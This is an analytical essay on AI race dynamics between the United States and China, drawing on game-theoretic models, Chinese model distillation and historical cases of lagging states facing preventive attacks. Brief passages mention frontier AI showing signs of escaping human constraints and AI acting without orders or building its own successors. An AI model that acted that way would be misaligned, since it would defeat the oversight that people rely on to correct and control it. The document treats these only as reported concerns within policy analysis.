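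A laggard that is far behind, or that could live with the leader's victory, has reason to wait. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. A laggard is dangerous when it is both hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning. If such a state catches up, the danger can fall, because it no longer has to cut corners to compete. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous. Catching up also raises the danger in Stafford and colleagues' model when enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak.

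The draft also shows how safety research can backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful AI they can if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. An advance that lowered the risk from 18 to 16 percent would therefore lead the laggard to deploy the most powerful AI it can, making a disaster more likely overall. The leader may also deploy early to stop a reckless rival from doing so first.

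There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players chose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more right away. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

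In the tests the researchers had registered in advance, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. A later exploratory analysis of 338 players found that those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. The rival's behaviour mattered more, as the odds that a player would choose Unsafe nearly doubled if the rival had just done so. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a disaster that would hurt both sides.

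### Whether a shared disaster restrains anyone

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller one, B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. Each country has an even chance of coming first if both move at the same pace, but a lower chance, x, if it keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates.

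Accelerating while the other country holds back pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, which makes the left side 24. If c is 15, both countries accelerate whatever they expect the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ends up with 45 but would have had 60 if both had held back. If c is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, so both can avoid the race if they trust each other. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, because it loses the 30 either way.

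The countries in this model are identical, so neither is behind, but the same arithmetic can be applied to a laggard. If accelerating would raise its chance of coming first from 20 to 40 percent, it gains 16, and any expected loss above that should deter it. If it is further behind and its chance would rise only from 5 to 10 percent, it gains 4, so a much smaller expected loss is enough to deter it. Once the leader has accelerated, however, either laggard does better by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues note that the results would change if two hasty programs were more dangerous than one.

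*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, models a race in which a failed AGI ruins both countries, whichever one deployed it. A government therefore expects the same loss from such a failure whether it finishes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect how strongly it prefers first place.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, the loser gets nothing, and there is an even chance of a disaster in which each country loses 200. Going first is better than coming second if AGI is worth more than 20, but a government should expect a net gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region", because governments in it deploy first even though they expect a net loss. If each country would lose 400 in the disaster, the region extends from 20 to 420. A government that considers itself more careful than its rival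 has a further reason to hurry, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster.

The result depends on the rival deploying its AGI anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would wait as long as the government did, waiting would avoid the disaster, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan accepts that the RAND model may describe governments before a race begins, and applies his own model to a race already under way.

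Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach almost the opposite conclusion by letting two developers change speed at any time. The danger in their model depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a steady rate. When the danger is low enough, both developers always race. When it is high enough, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, but a pattern they call "pacing" is. The leader advances a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. The follower races the whole time, which adds nothing to the danger because only the most advanced AI counts.

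This would let a trailing power hurry without endangering anyone. The assumption is plausible if the follower mostly repeats what the leader has already learned to do safely, but less so if it skips the precautions that made the leader's work safe. Pacing is also harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress for a time, because one that breaks the pattern can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

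### How racing can defeat itself

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes a government's opponents more likely to race. Speeding up may therefore improve its position less than it hopes.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing risks war and loss of control of the AI. They also argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have enough power over their own country to make a coup much easier. Their concern is American democracy, but China's leaders might be equally reluctant to give a company or a military agency that much power.

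Katzke and Futerman also describe a dilemma for the leader. If foreign spies can steal its research, its rivals can keep up easily and the leader gains little by racing. If they can't, the rivals may see force as the only way to stop it. A trailing power that can copy what it needs therefore has less reason to attack. They cite a war game in which countries losing the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. It was only a game, but a real state might also give up on racing if it were too far behind.

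### Adding the risk of sabotage

None of these models lets one country disable the other's program. A trailing power that expects sabotage has another reason to hurry, because a shorter project gives the saboteur less time. The following figures are only an illustration.

Suppose a project will take 24 months, and the leader has a constant 3 percent monthly hazard of disabling it. The project survives with a chance of exp(−0.03 × 24), or 0.49. If the developers skip enough safety work to finish in 16 months, the chance rises to exp(−0.03 × 16), or 0.62. But skipping that work may cause an accident that ruins the project. If an accident is exactly as bad as sabotage, haste pays as long as

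0.62 × (1 − accident risk) > 0.49.

The government should therefore accept an accident risk of up to about 21 percent. The limit falls to about 11 percent if an accident would hurt the country as well as the project, and so do as much harm as success would do good.

Haste may also provoke more sabotage. A leader that sees its rival speeding up has less time to act and may try harder.

| Monthly hazard if the project speeds up | Chance it survives 16 months | Highest accident risk worth taking |
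|---|---|---|
| 3% | 62% | 21% |
| 3.5% | 57% | 15% |
| 4% | 53% | 8% |
| 4.5% | 49% | None |

Above 4.5 percent a month, racing is no longer worthwhile even if it is perfectly safe, because the shorter project is more likely to be lost than the longer one.

Better protection would help as much as haste. If the developers kept to 24 months but guarded the project well enough to lower the hazard from 3 to 2 percent a month, it would have the same 62 percent chance of surviving, and they could finish their safety tests. Attacking the leader would probably raise the hazard. If a war raised it to 10 percent a month, a 24-month project would have only a 9 percent chance of surviving.

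The assumption of a constant hazard fits covert sabotage, which could come at any time. If the leader instead plans to strike only when its rival is about to succeed, finishing early gives the trailing power much less protection, because the last few weeks before completion will come whether the project takes 16 months or 24.

### What Chinese companies do

The best-documented shortcut in the Chinese AI industry is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This doesn't require skipping safety tests. The main allegations that Chinese companies do this come from a joint advisory by the National Security Agency and two other American agencies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

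In the advisory, the three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting answers from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on users in China. The agencies say this distillation greatly shortens development and lowers its cost, and is the core of the companies' strategy. They accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

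In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November 2026 Reuters article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In the same article, an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

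If the allegations are broadly right, distillation gives China a reason not to attack the American AI industry, because shutting down American models would also cut off a source of training material. Distillation also weakens the fear of permanently falling behind, because it is a cheap way to keep up. But it works only on models that outsiders can use. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, Chinese developers would lose much of this help just as the gap was becoming harder to see.

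Moonshot, one of the six companies in the advisory, has also given up some capability for safety. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model that it describes as its most capable of that size, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

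Moonshot made a real but modest sacrifice, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 percent. The company also had to act before the release, because nobody can recall published weights. Most customers don't pay for hacking skill, and Moonshot advertises the model's coding, which it says rivals that of the top American models. Still, a developer that cared only about catching up would have had no reason to remove the material. In the race models, safety is a single quantity that a laggard gives up for speed, but Moonshot seems to have taken a shortcut in one area and shown restraint in another.

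### What the Chinese government seems to want

None of this shows that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to train models cheaply and release them quickly. The American advisory says only that the six companies probably acted with the government's "awareness", not that the government directed them. Moonshot's caution is also poor evidence of government policy, because a state that wanted an AI for cyberattacks could train one in secret, whatever a company removed from its public model.

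Rendall and colleagues point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Some of them probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

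The open release of Chinese models is consistent with this picture. A government that expected one breakthrough to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop its companies from sharing their best models with everyone, including the leading state. But public behaviour can't rule out a secret program, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

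Recent official statements put more weight on safety. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. The effect of these promises will depend on what the standards require of the most advanced developers. Binding rules would make it harder for Chinese companies to save time by cutting tests, though the government might exempt a project of its own.

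Later that month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

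An essay in a party journal suggests that some people close to the leadership take superintelligence more seriously than the older picture of an indifferent China implies, though it is not a government decision. That could make Beijing more cautious or more frightened. In the RAND model, a government that sees a greater shared danger has more reason to hold back, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. But a government that believes in an intelligence explosion also has more reason to fear that the United States will start one first. China's earlier doubts about AGI gave it little reason either to join an agreement to slow development or to attack.

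## How lagging states answered rivals' breakthrough technologies

A state racing to catch up must get through a period when its program is large enough to worry the leader but too weak to protect the country. Governments have faced this with battleships, nuclear weapons and missile defences. Japan attacked in 1941, but the lagging states in the six cases below did not strike the leader first. The cases therefore can't show how often lagging states hold back, but they do show what a government can do instead of striking and how long that may take.

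### Germany and the fear of a second Copenhagen

In 1807 Britain, at war with Napoleon, feared that he would seize neutral Denmark's navy, so it bombarded Copenhagen and took the fleet. Ninety years later, Germany began to build a battle fleet, and many Germans thought the Royal Navy might destroy it in port. Jonathan Steinberg's *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966) examines this fear. Of the six cases, Germany's is the closest match to a trailing AI power that expects a disabling attack.

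According to the historian Holger Herwig, quoted on the website Weapons and Warfare, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's and expected London to hesitate to fight it for fear of losing its overseas possessions. Suppose Britain had 60 battleships and Germany 40. Britain would probably win a battle, but if it lost 30 ships it might no longer be able to face France and Russia.

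The plan's weakness was that Germany would be vulnerable while it built the fleet. Five German battleships wouldn't alarm Britain and 40 might deter it, but 20 could alarm it without being able to do it much harm. Tirpitz called this period the "danger zone". It kept getting longer because Britain went on building too. In 1909, more than ten years into the program, Tirpitz thought Germany needed another five or six years to get through it.

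The fear had some basis. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, twice suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, and the king refused. In early 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the German port of Kiel, where some parents kept their children home from school. Fisher may have encouraged the fear in order to hold Germany back.

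Germany responded patiently at first. Laws set the size of the fleet years in advance, and the navy ordered about three large ships a year. In 1905 Tirpitz resisted calls from the Kaiser and nationalist campaigners for a much bigger program, partly because such a program might give Britain a reason to attack. Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor from 1900 to 1909, compared Germany to a caterpillar that had to be careful until it became a butterfly.

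In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. This erased much of Britain's naval lead and tempted Germany to build faster. Germany ordered four large ships a year from 1908, and Britain responded by ordering eight in 1909. By 1912, German law provided for 61 capital ships and 72 submarines, according to the German military historian Michael Epkenhans.

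When Moltke pressed the Kaiser for an early war in December 1912, Tirpitz asked to wait another eighteen months so that Germany could finish widening the Kiel Canal for its new battleships. When war came in 1914, Britain still led by roughly three to two in modern battleships. It blockaded Germany from a distance and never tried to seize the German fleet in port.

The naval program did lasting damage to Germany's position by helping to push Britain towards France and Russia. It did little harm to the quality of German ships, which proved hard to sink. Britain, the leader, was the side that cut corners on safety. To fire faster, its crews left explosive charges in the open and blast doors unsecured, and many historians blame this for the explosions that destroyed three British battlecruisers at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

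### The Soviet Union under the American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after it dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Stalin, who already knew a good deal about the American project from spies, ordered a crash program within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. He put Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, in charge.

Stalin worried mainly that Washington would use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to extract concessions. He doesn't seem to have expected an American attack in the near future. In public he played the bomb down, telling a journalist in 1946 that it could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war.

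A Soviet first strike would have made little sense. Soviet bombers could not reach the United States and return, so an attack would have left American bomb production untouched. But the Soviet army was close to Western Europe, and its ability to invade in effect gave Stalin a deterrent while his scientists worked on a bomb. American planners expected the army to overrun most of the continent within weeks of a war starting. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, too few to be sure of stopping it.

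Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but Beria insisted on the one known to work. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two.

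Espionage could not have saved the Soviet bomb program much more time than it did, because producing the plutonium was the slowest part of the work. The Soviet Union had to find and mine uranium, then build a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. A trailing AI power is in a similar position if it steals a model or a training method but lacks chips.

American intelligence badly misjudged when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. A few American officers and intellectuals had talked of preventive war, but a government that believes it has four more years feels little pressure to decide. American complacency may have protected the Soviet program better than secrecy alone could have.

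The Soviet rush to build an atomic bomb harmed many people. When the first plutonium reactor broke down in early 1949, managers had workers recover its irradiated uranium so that none would go to waste, and many received dangerous doses of radiation. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied drinking water to villages downstream. A government that felt exposed chose speed over safety, and its choices are the clearest historical support for the worry that a trailing AI power would cut safety work.

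### China between two hostile superpowers

China decided in May 1958 to build nuclear weapons to provide for its own security, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012). The United States had hinted at nuclear attacks on China during the crises of the 1950s. The Soviet Union helped with the program at first, but withdrew its experts in 1960 as the two countries fell out.

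American officials seriously discussed stopping China's nuclear program by force. Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending covert paramilitary teams to destroy them, and American officials raised the idea of preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials (National Security Archive, 2001). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wasn't interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy really wanted a joint attack.

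One argument against a strike was that a Chinese bomb would change less than people feared. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) describes a study that concluded the United States would remain so much stronger than China that it could still respond to Chinese aggression as before. The study predicted that future conflicts would largely resemble the border skirmishes and guerrilla wars of the time, and recommended no change of policy. US officials also understood why China wanted the bomb. A State Department paper of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, discussed the bomb's "direct military value" in deterring an attack on Chinese territory.

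China's leaders knew that an attack was possible. In September 1964 they considered postponing their first test until they had built safer plants in the mountainous interior, but they went ahead and exploded the first bomb on October 16. They also built the inland plants, some of them partly underground. The first test came six years after the decision to build a bomb, and China tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

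China faced a second threat after it had nuclear weapons. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island, and larger clashes followed. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. China agreed to border talks, dispersed its leaders from the capital in October and put its forces on alert.

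The ambush complicates the claim that China never struck first. China started the shooting, apparently to show that Moscow couldn't bully it. But it attacked border guards rather than the weapons that threatened its nuclear program, and it moved towards negotiation when the Soviet Union escalated. A trailing AI power might likewise start a small clash as a warning, and the leader might treat it as grounds for a much larger attack.

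China also took at least one extraordinary safety risk. In a test in October 1966, it fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead about 900 kilometres across its own territory. The test worked, but if the missile had gone off course, the warhead could have fallen on Chinese towns.

### How Moscow stopped copying Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into defences against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Soviet leaders thought its purpose was to let the United States strike first and then stop whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left to fire back. Their reaction came during a wider Soviet scare about surprise attack.

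Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of a senior Soviet official to reconstruct Moscow's response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet scientists were sceptical early on, and a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry nonetheless wanted a program to match SDI, and it got one in July 1985. Two large packages of projects covered defences on the ground and weapons in space, and aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the government decided to deploy it.

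One of these projects suffered from haste. The industry had planned to launch a demonstration version of a laser weapon by the end of 1987. The new schedule moved the flight up to as early as 1986, although that meant launching a mock-up with little working equipment. By the time the rocket was ready in May 1987, the leadership had cancelled most of the experiments because it worried that the launch would hurt arms control talks. The spacecraft then failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and work on its successor stopped within months.

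In July 1987 the Soviet military and defence industry presented plans to defeat American missile defences, which was cheaper than copying them. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, which would give the defences less time to hit them, or spin so that a laser couldn't heat one spot for long. Engineers also studied a version of the Soviet Union's largest missile with eight separate second stages. If 100 such missiles took off, the defences would soon face 800 targets. Other projects targeted the American satellites directly.

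Moscow never deployed the missile countermeasures, because it didn't have to. The plans were insurance in case arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. Podvig argues that having these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in their nuclear forces without first getting limits on SDI.

Podvig's evidence suggests that the Soviet response to SDI is unlikely to have strained the economy much. Most of the expensive projects were under way before SDI, and most of the rest never got beyond paper studies. This counts against the view, held by others, that SDI helped defeat the Soviet Union by confronting it with a race it couldn't afford. Podvig's documents come mainly from one official's collection and may not reflect everything the leaders feared, but they fit the outcome well.

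If the Soviet Union had gone to war in 1984 to stop SDI, it would have fought over a missile shield that the United States never built. A trailing AI power could make the same mistake if it assumed the leader would build what it announced. The trailing power might also have a cheaper option than building an equal AI, since it may only need to keep the leader's AI from defeating its nuclear forces or computer networks.

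### Two programs that were attacked

The lagging states described so far were able to keep working on their programs. Iraq and Iran show what governments do after an enemy has damaged theirs.

#### Iraq after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Many politicians have since credited the raid with keeping Iraq from getting the bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*.

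The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. The CIA thought the reactor could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis estimated 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. On those figures, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to produce enough for one bomb, if nobody noticed. But French technicians worked at the site every day, and Reiter thinks they would probably have caught any attempt. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

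After the raid, Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq wanted inspectors to confirm the reactor was gone, so it stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants.

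Some of that growth might have come anyway, since Iraq was at war with Iran and had already shown interest in a bomb. Reiter also relies partly on the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, who contradict each other. The bigger program was slower in one respect, because Iraq had to switch from producing plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved difficult. Iraq still had no weapon by 1991. Jafar had estimated that it would have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

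Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, takes a middle position based on newer Iraqi sources. She finds that the raid on Osirak set off a new covert weapons program but forced Iraq onto a harder technical route. A decade later, despite much waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to 1979, so the two disagree about how much of a program existed before the raid, but they agree that Iraq tried much harder afterwards.

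After Israel bombed its Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq did not retaliate but pursued nuclear weapons in secret. It was already at war with Iran and had no good way to destroy Israel's nuclear program.

#### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 21. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* reports that the Trump administration said the damage was severe, but that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs for the United Nations, judged that the strikes had delayed the program by only months. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and at an American base in Qatar near the end.

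Iran then restricted what outsiders could see. The day before the war, it had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, as Reuters reports in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has not let them return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

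Iran also kept negotiating. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held talks in Geneva that Omani mediators called productive (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*). The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran hit back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil. An interim deal in June stopped the large-scale fighting, but each side accuses the other of breaking it.

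Since then, Iran has moved further from international oversight but has not abandoned it. Members of parliament submitted a bill in September to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Four days later, the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee had said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently. Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon, and with the inspectors shut out, outsiders can't say with much confidence how close it is to having one.

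Iran was in talks with Washington when it was attacked in June 2025 and again in February 2026. It did not strike first either time, although it had spent years arming groups that attacked Israel, and waiting did not save its nuclear program. A government that expects a disabling attack on its AI could reasonably conclude that negotiations alone offer little protection. It could also notice that Iran's most effective response was to block a shipping route, which was unrelated to its rivals' nuclear programs.

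### Six responses compared

| Case | What leaders feared | What they chose | Time to catch up | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1898–1914 | A British raid on the fleet | Steady building and cautious diplomacy, then a faster race | Never; about two-thirds of Britain's strength after 16 years | Little on the German side |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | American pressure backed by the bomb | Spying, a crash program and a large army near Western Europe | 4 years | Severe harm to workers and nearby villages |
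| China, 1958–69 | Nuclear threats and strikes on its program | A crash program, inland plants and, in 1969, talks | 6 years to a first bomb; over 20 to a missile that could reach the American mainland | A live warhead flown across its own territory |
| Soviet Union, 1983–87 | A shield that would stop its missiles | An imitation of SDI, then cheap countermeasures | It stopped trying to match SDI after about 2 years | No clear harm, though one rushed launch failed |
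| Iraq, 1981–91 | Further Israeli attacks | A larger, secret program | No bomb after 10 years | Inspectors did not see the weapons work |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Further attacks | Retaliation, secrecy and talks | No known bomb | Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites |

Safety suffered most in the two crash programs to build a first bomb. In Iraq and Iran the problem was secrecy, as attacks left outsiders knowing less about the surviving work. Something similar could happen in AI, since a government whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to let foreign experts test its models.

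### Why none of them attacked first

The simplest reason lagging states didn't strike first is that they couldn't have destroyed what they feared. Germany couldn't sink the Royal Navy in one blow, and Soviet bombers couldn't reach American bomb factories. An open attack would have brought on the war they wanted to avoid, at the worst time for them. These limits still apply to missile strikes on American data centres, but less so to cyberattacks, which can reach the leader's program from anywhere, so the older cases are less reassuring about covert sabotage.

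The Soviet response to the American atomic bomb is an encouraging example. Stalin used agents inside the bomb project to copy the weapon. Wrecking equipment would have exposed them and ended the flow of secrets. A trailing power with access to the leader's AI laboratories faces the same choice between copying and sabotage.

Most of these governments also had some other way to make attacking them dangerous. The Soviet Union had its army, and later its missiles. China in 1964 had no usable nuclear weapons, but it had a vast territory and army. Iraq in 1981 could do little to Israel, and Iran's missiles and allies were not enough to deter an attack. Six cases are too few to prove that the ability to retaliate explains the outcomes, but the pattern fits the theory. A nuclear-armed China falling behind in AI seems closer to the Soviet Union in 1983 than to Iraq in 1981 because it could retaliate.

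Finally, the nuclear latecomers could expect the danger to end. Once a country has a few bombs that could survive an attack, it matters much less that its rival has thousands, and the rival's progress doesn't increase the work of building the first one. Germany had no fixed target like this, because every new British ship increased the number it needed to build.

The AI race may be closer to the naval race. Suppose a trailing power is 8 months behind and works 25 percent faster than the leader. It gains a quarter of a month each month and catches up in 32 months. If the leader then uses its own AI to speed up its research by 25 percent, the gap stops closing. The trailing power may never reach a point where it can relax. Nobody knows how good an AI would have to be to deter an attack by a better one.

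In other ways, catching up should be easier for China than it was for Stalin, because China can distill rivals' models without a spy inside their labs. But if the chip shortage kept China behind for good while AI came to look decisive, Chinese leaders would no longer expect to catch up. That expectation made waiting bearable for Soviet leaders in 1945 and Chinese leaders in 1958.

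## Signs that could trigger a strike, and how often they mislead

A trailing power that decides to wait still has to watch the leader, in case waiting turns out to be a mistake. Sooner or later it will see something that looks like the start of a breakaway or an attack. A trigger is an observed event that a state treats as its reason to strike. Governments don't publish their triggers, but the most likely ones are easy to guess.

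| Sign | Alarming reading | Innocent explanation | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | A decisive model is months away | A company is training its next product or serving more customers | The buildings and their cooling, but not what the chips are doing |
| Sudden secrecy | A breakthrough worth hiding | Fear of spies or business rivals | The silence, but not the reason for it |
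| Models kept for internal use | AI is building its own successors | The models are unfinished, too costly or unsafe to sell | Little, except through leaks and company statements |
| State takeover of laboratories | A military crash program | Tighter security after a theft or an accident | A formal takeover, but not quiet cooperation |
| Hardened data centres | The leader expects to fight | Protection against drones like those that hit Amazon's sites | Construction work, but not better software or vetting of staff |
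| A burst of intrusions | Preparation for a disabling attack | Ordinary spying, crime, or AI acting without orders | Some of the intrusions, but rarely who is behind them |

Most of these signs suggest that the leader is pulling away, which might tempt a trailing power to strike preventively. Only the intrusions, and perhaps the hardening, suggest that an attack is close.

Some signs have been accurate in the past. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, and they were. But companies now routinely hide their methods from each other, so silence from an AI laboratory is much weaker evidence.

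Hardening a data centre against attack is especially easy to misread. It makes the site a less tempting target, which should make a crisis safer. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation, because a state planning to ignore threats of sabotage would also protect its sites first.

The same event can also mean different things in different countries. Jason Ross Arnold, who criticised the MAIM thesis in AI Frontiers, notes that China's leading AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on request. Beijing would therefore learn more from a state takeover of an American laboratory than Washington would from a takeover of a Chinese one.

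### How much one sign is worth

Suppose a trailing power thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the leader is preparing to attack, and then detects a burst of intrusions. Such a burst would occur in 80 percent of cases where an attack was coming and 10 percent of cases where it wasn't. Many officials would conclude that an attack was probably coming.

They would be wrong. Out of 1,000 situations like this, an attack would be coming in 10, and the intrusions would appear in 8 of those. The intrusions would also appear in 99 of the 990 harmless cases, so only 8 of the 107 alarms, or about 7.5 percent, would be real. That is far below the 60 percent strike threshold in the earlier example, and well below even the 20 percent threshold of a state that could gain a lot by going first.

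The result depends heavily on what the government believed beforehand and on how many signs it sees. The figures below assume that each new sign is as informative as the first and independent of the others:

| Estimate before any sign | After one sign | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 39% | 84% |
| 3% | 20% | 66% | 94% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 98% |

A single sign shouldn't lead any state to strike in a calm year, but in a tense year, when the estimate starts at 3 percent, the same sign raises it to roughly the lower threshold for striking.

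The weak point is the assumption that the signs are independent. A company that begins a very large training run will probably also say less about its work, guard the site better and keep the new model to itself for a while. An analyst who treats these as four separate warnings is counting one event four times. Suppose a second sign follows the first in 90 percent of real cases and 60 percent of harmless ones. The second sign then raises the estimate only from 7.5 to about 11 percent, and a third of the same kind raises it to about 15 percent.

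Missing signs are evidence too. If the trailing power looks for the burst of intrusions and doesn't find it, its estimate should fall from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. But intelligence officers have little career incentive to report that nothing happened.

### The Soviet search for signs of attack

In 1981 the Soviet Union began a program that made several of these mistakes. It became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers that their main task was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018).

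By the mid-1980s the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators of a coming war. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe it in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, using files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Some indicators were sensible, such as changes in military communications. Others involved the White House parking lot, or assumed that NATO would slaughter cattle en masse before a war because the Soviet bloc might do so. According to the Nuclear Museum, officers in London were also to watch the price of blood at donor centres, although British donors were unpaid.

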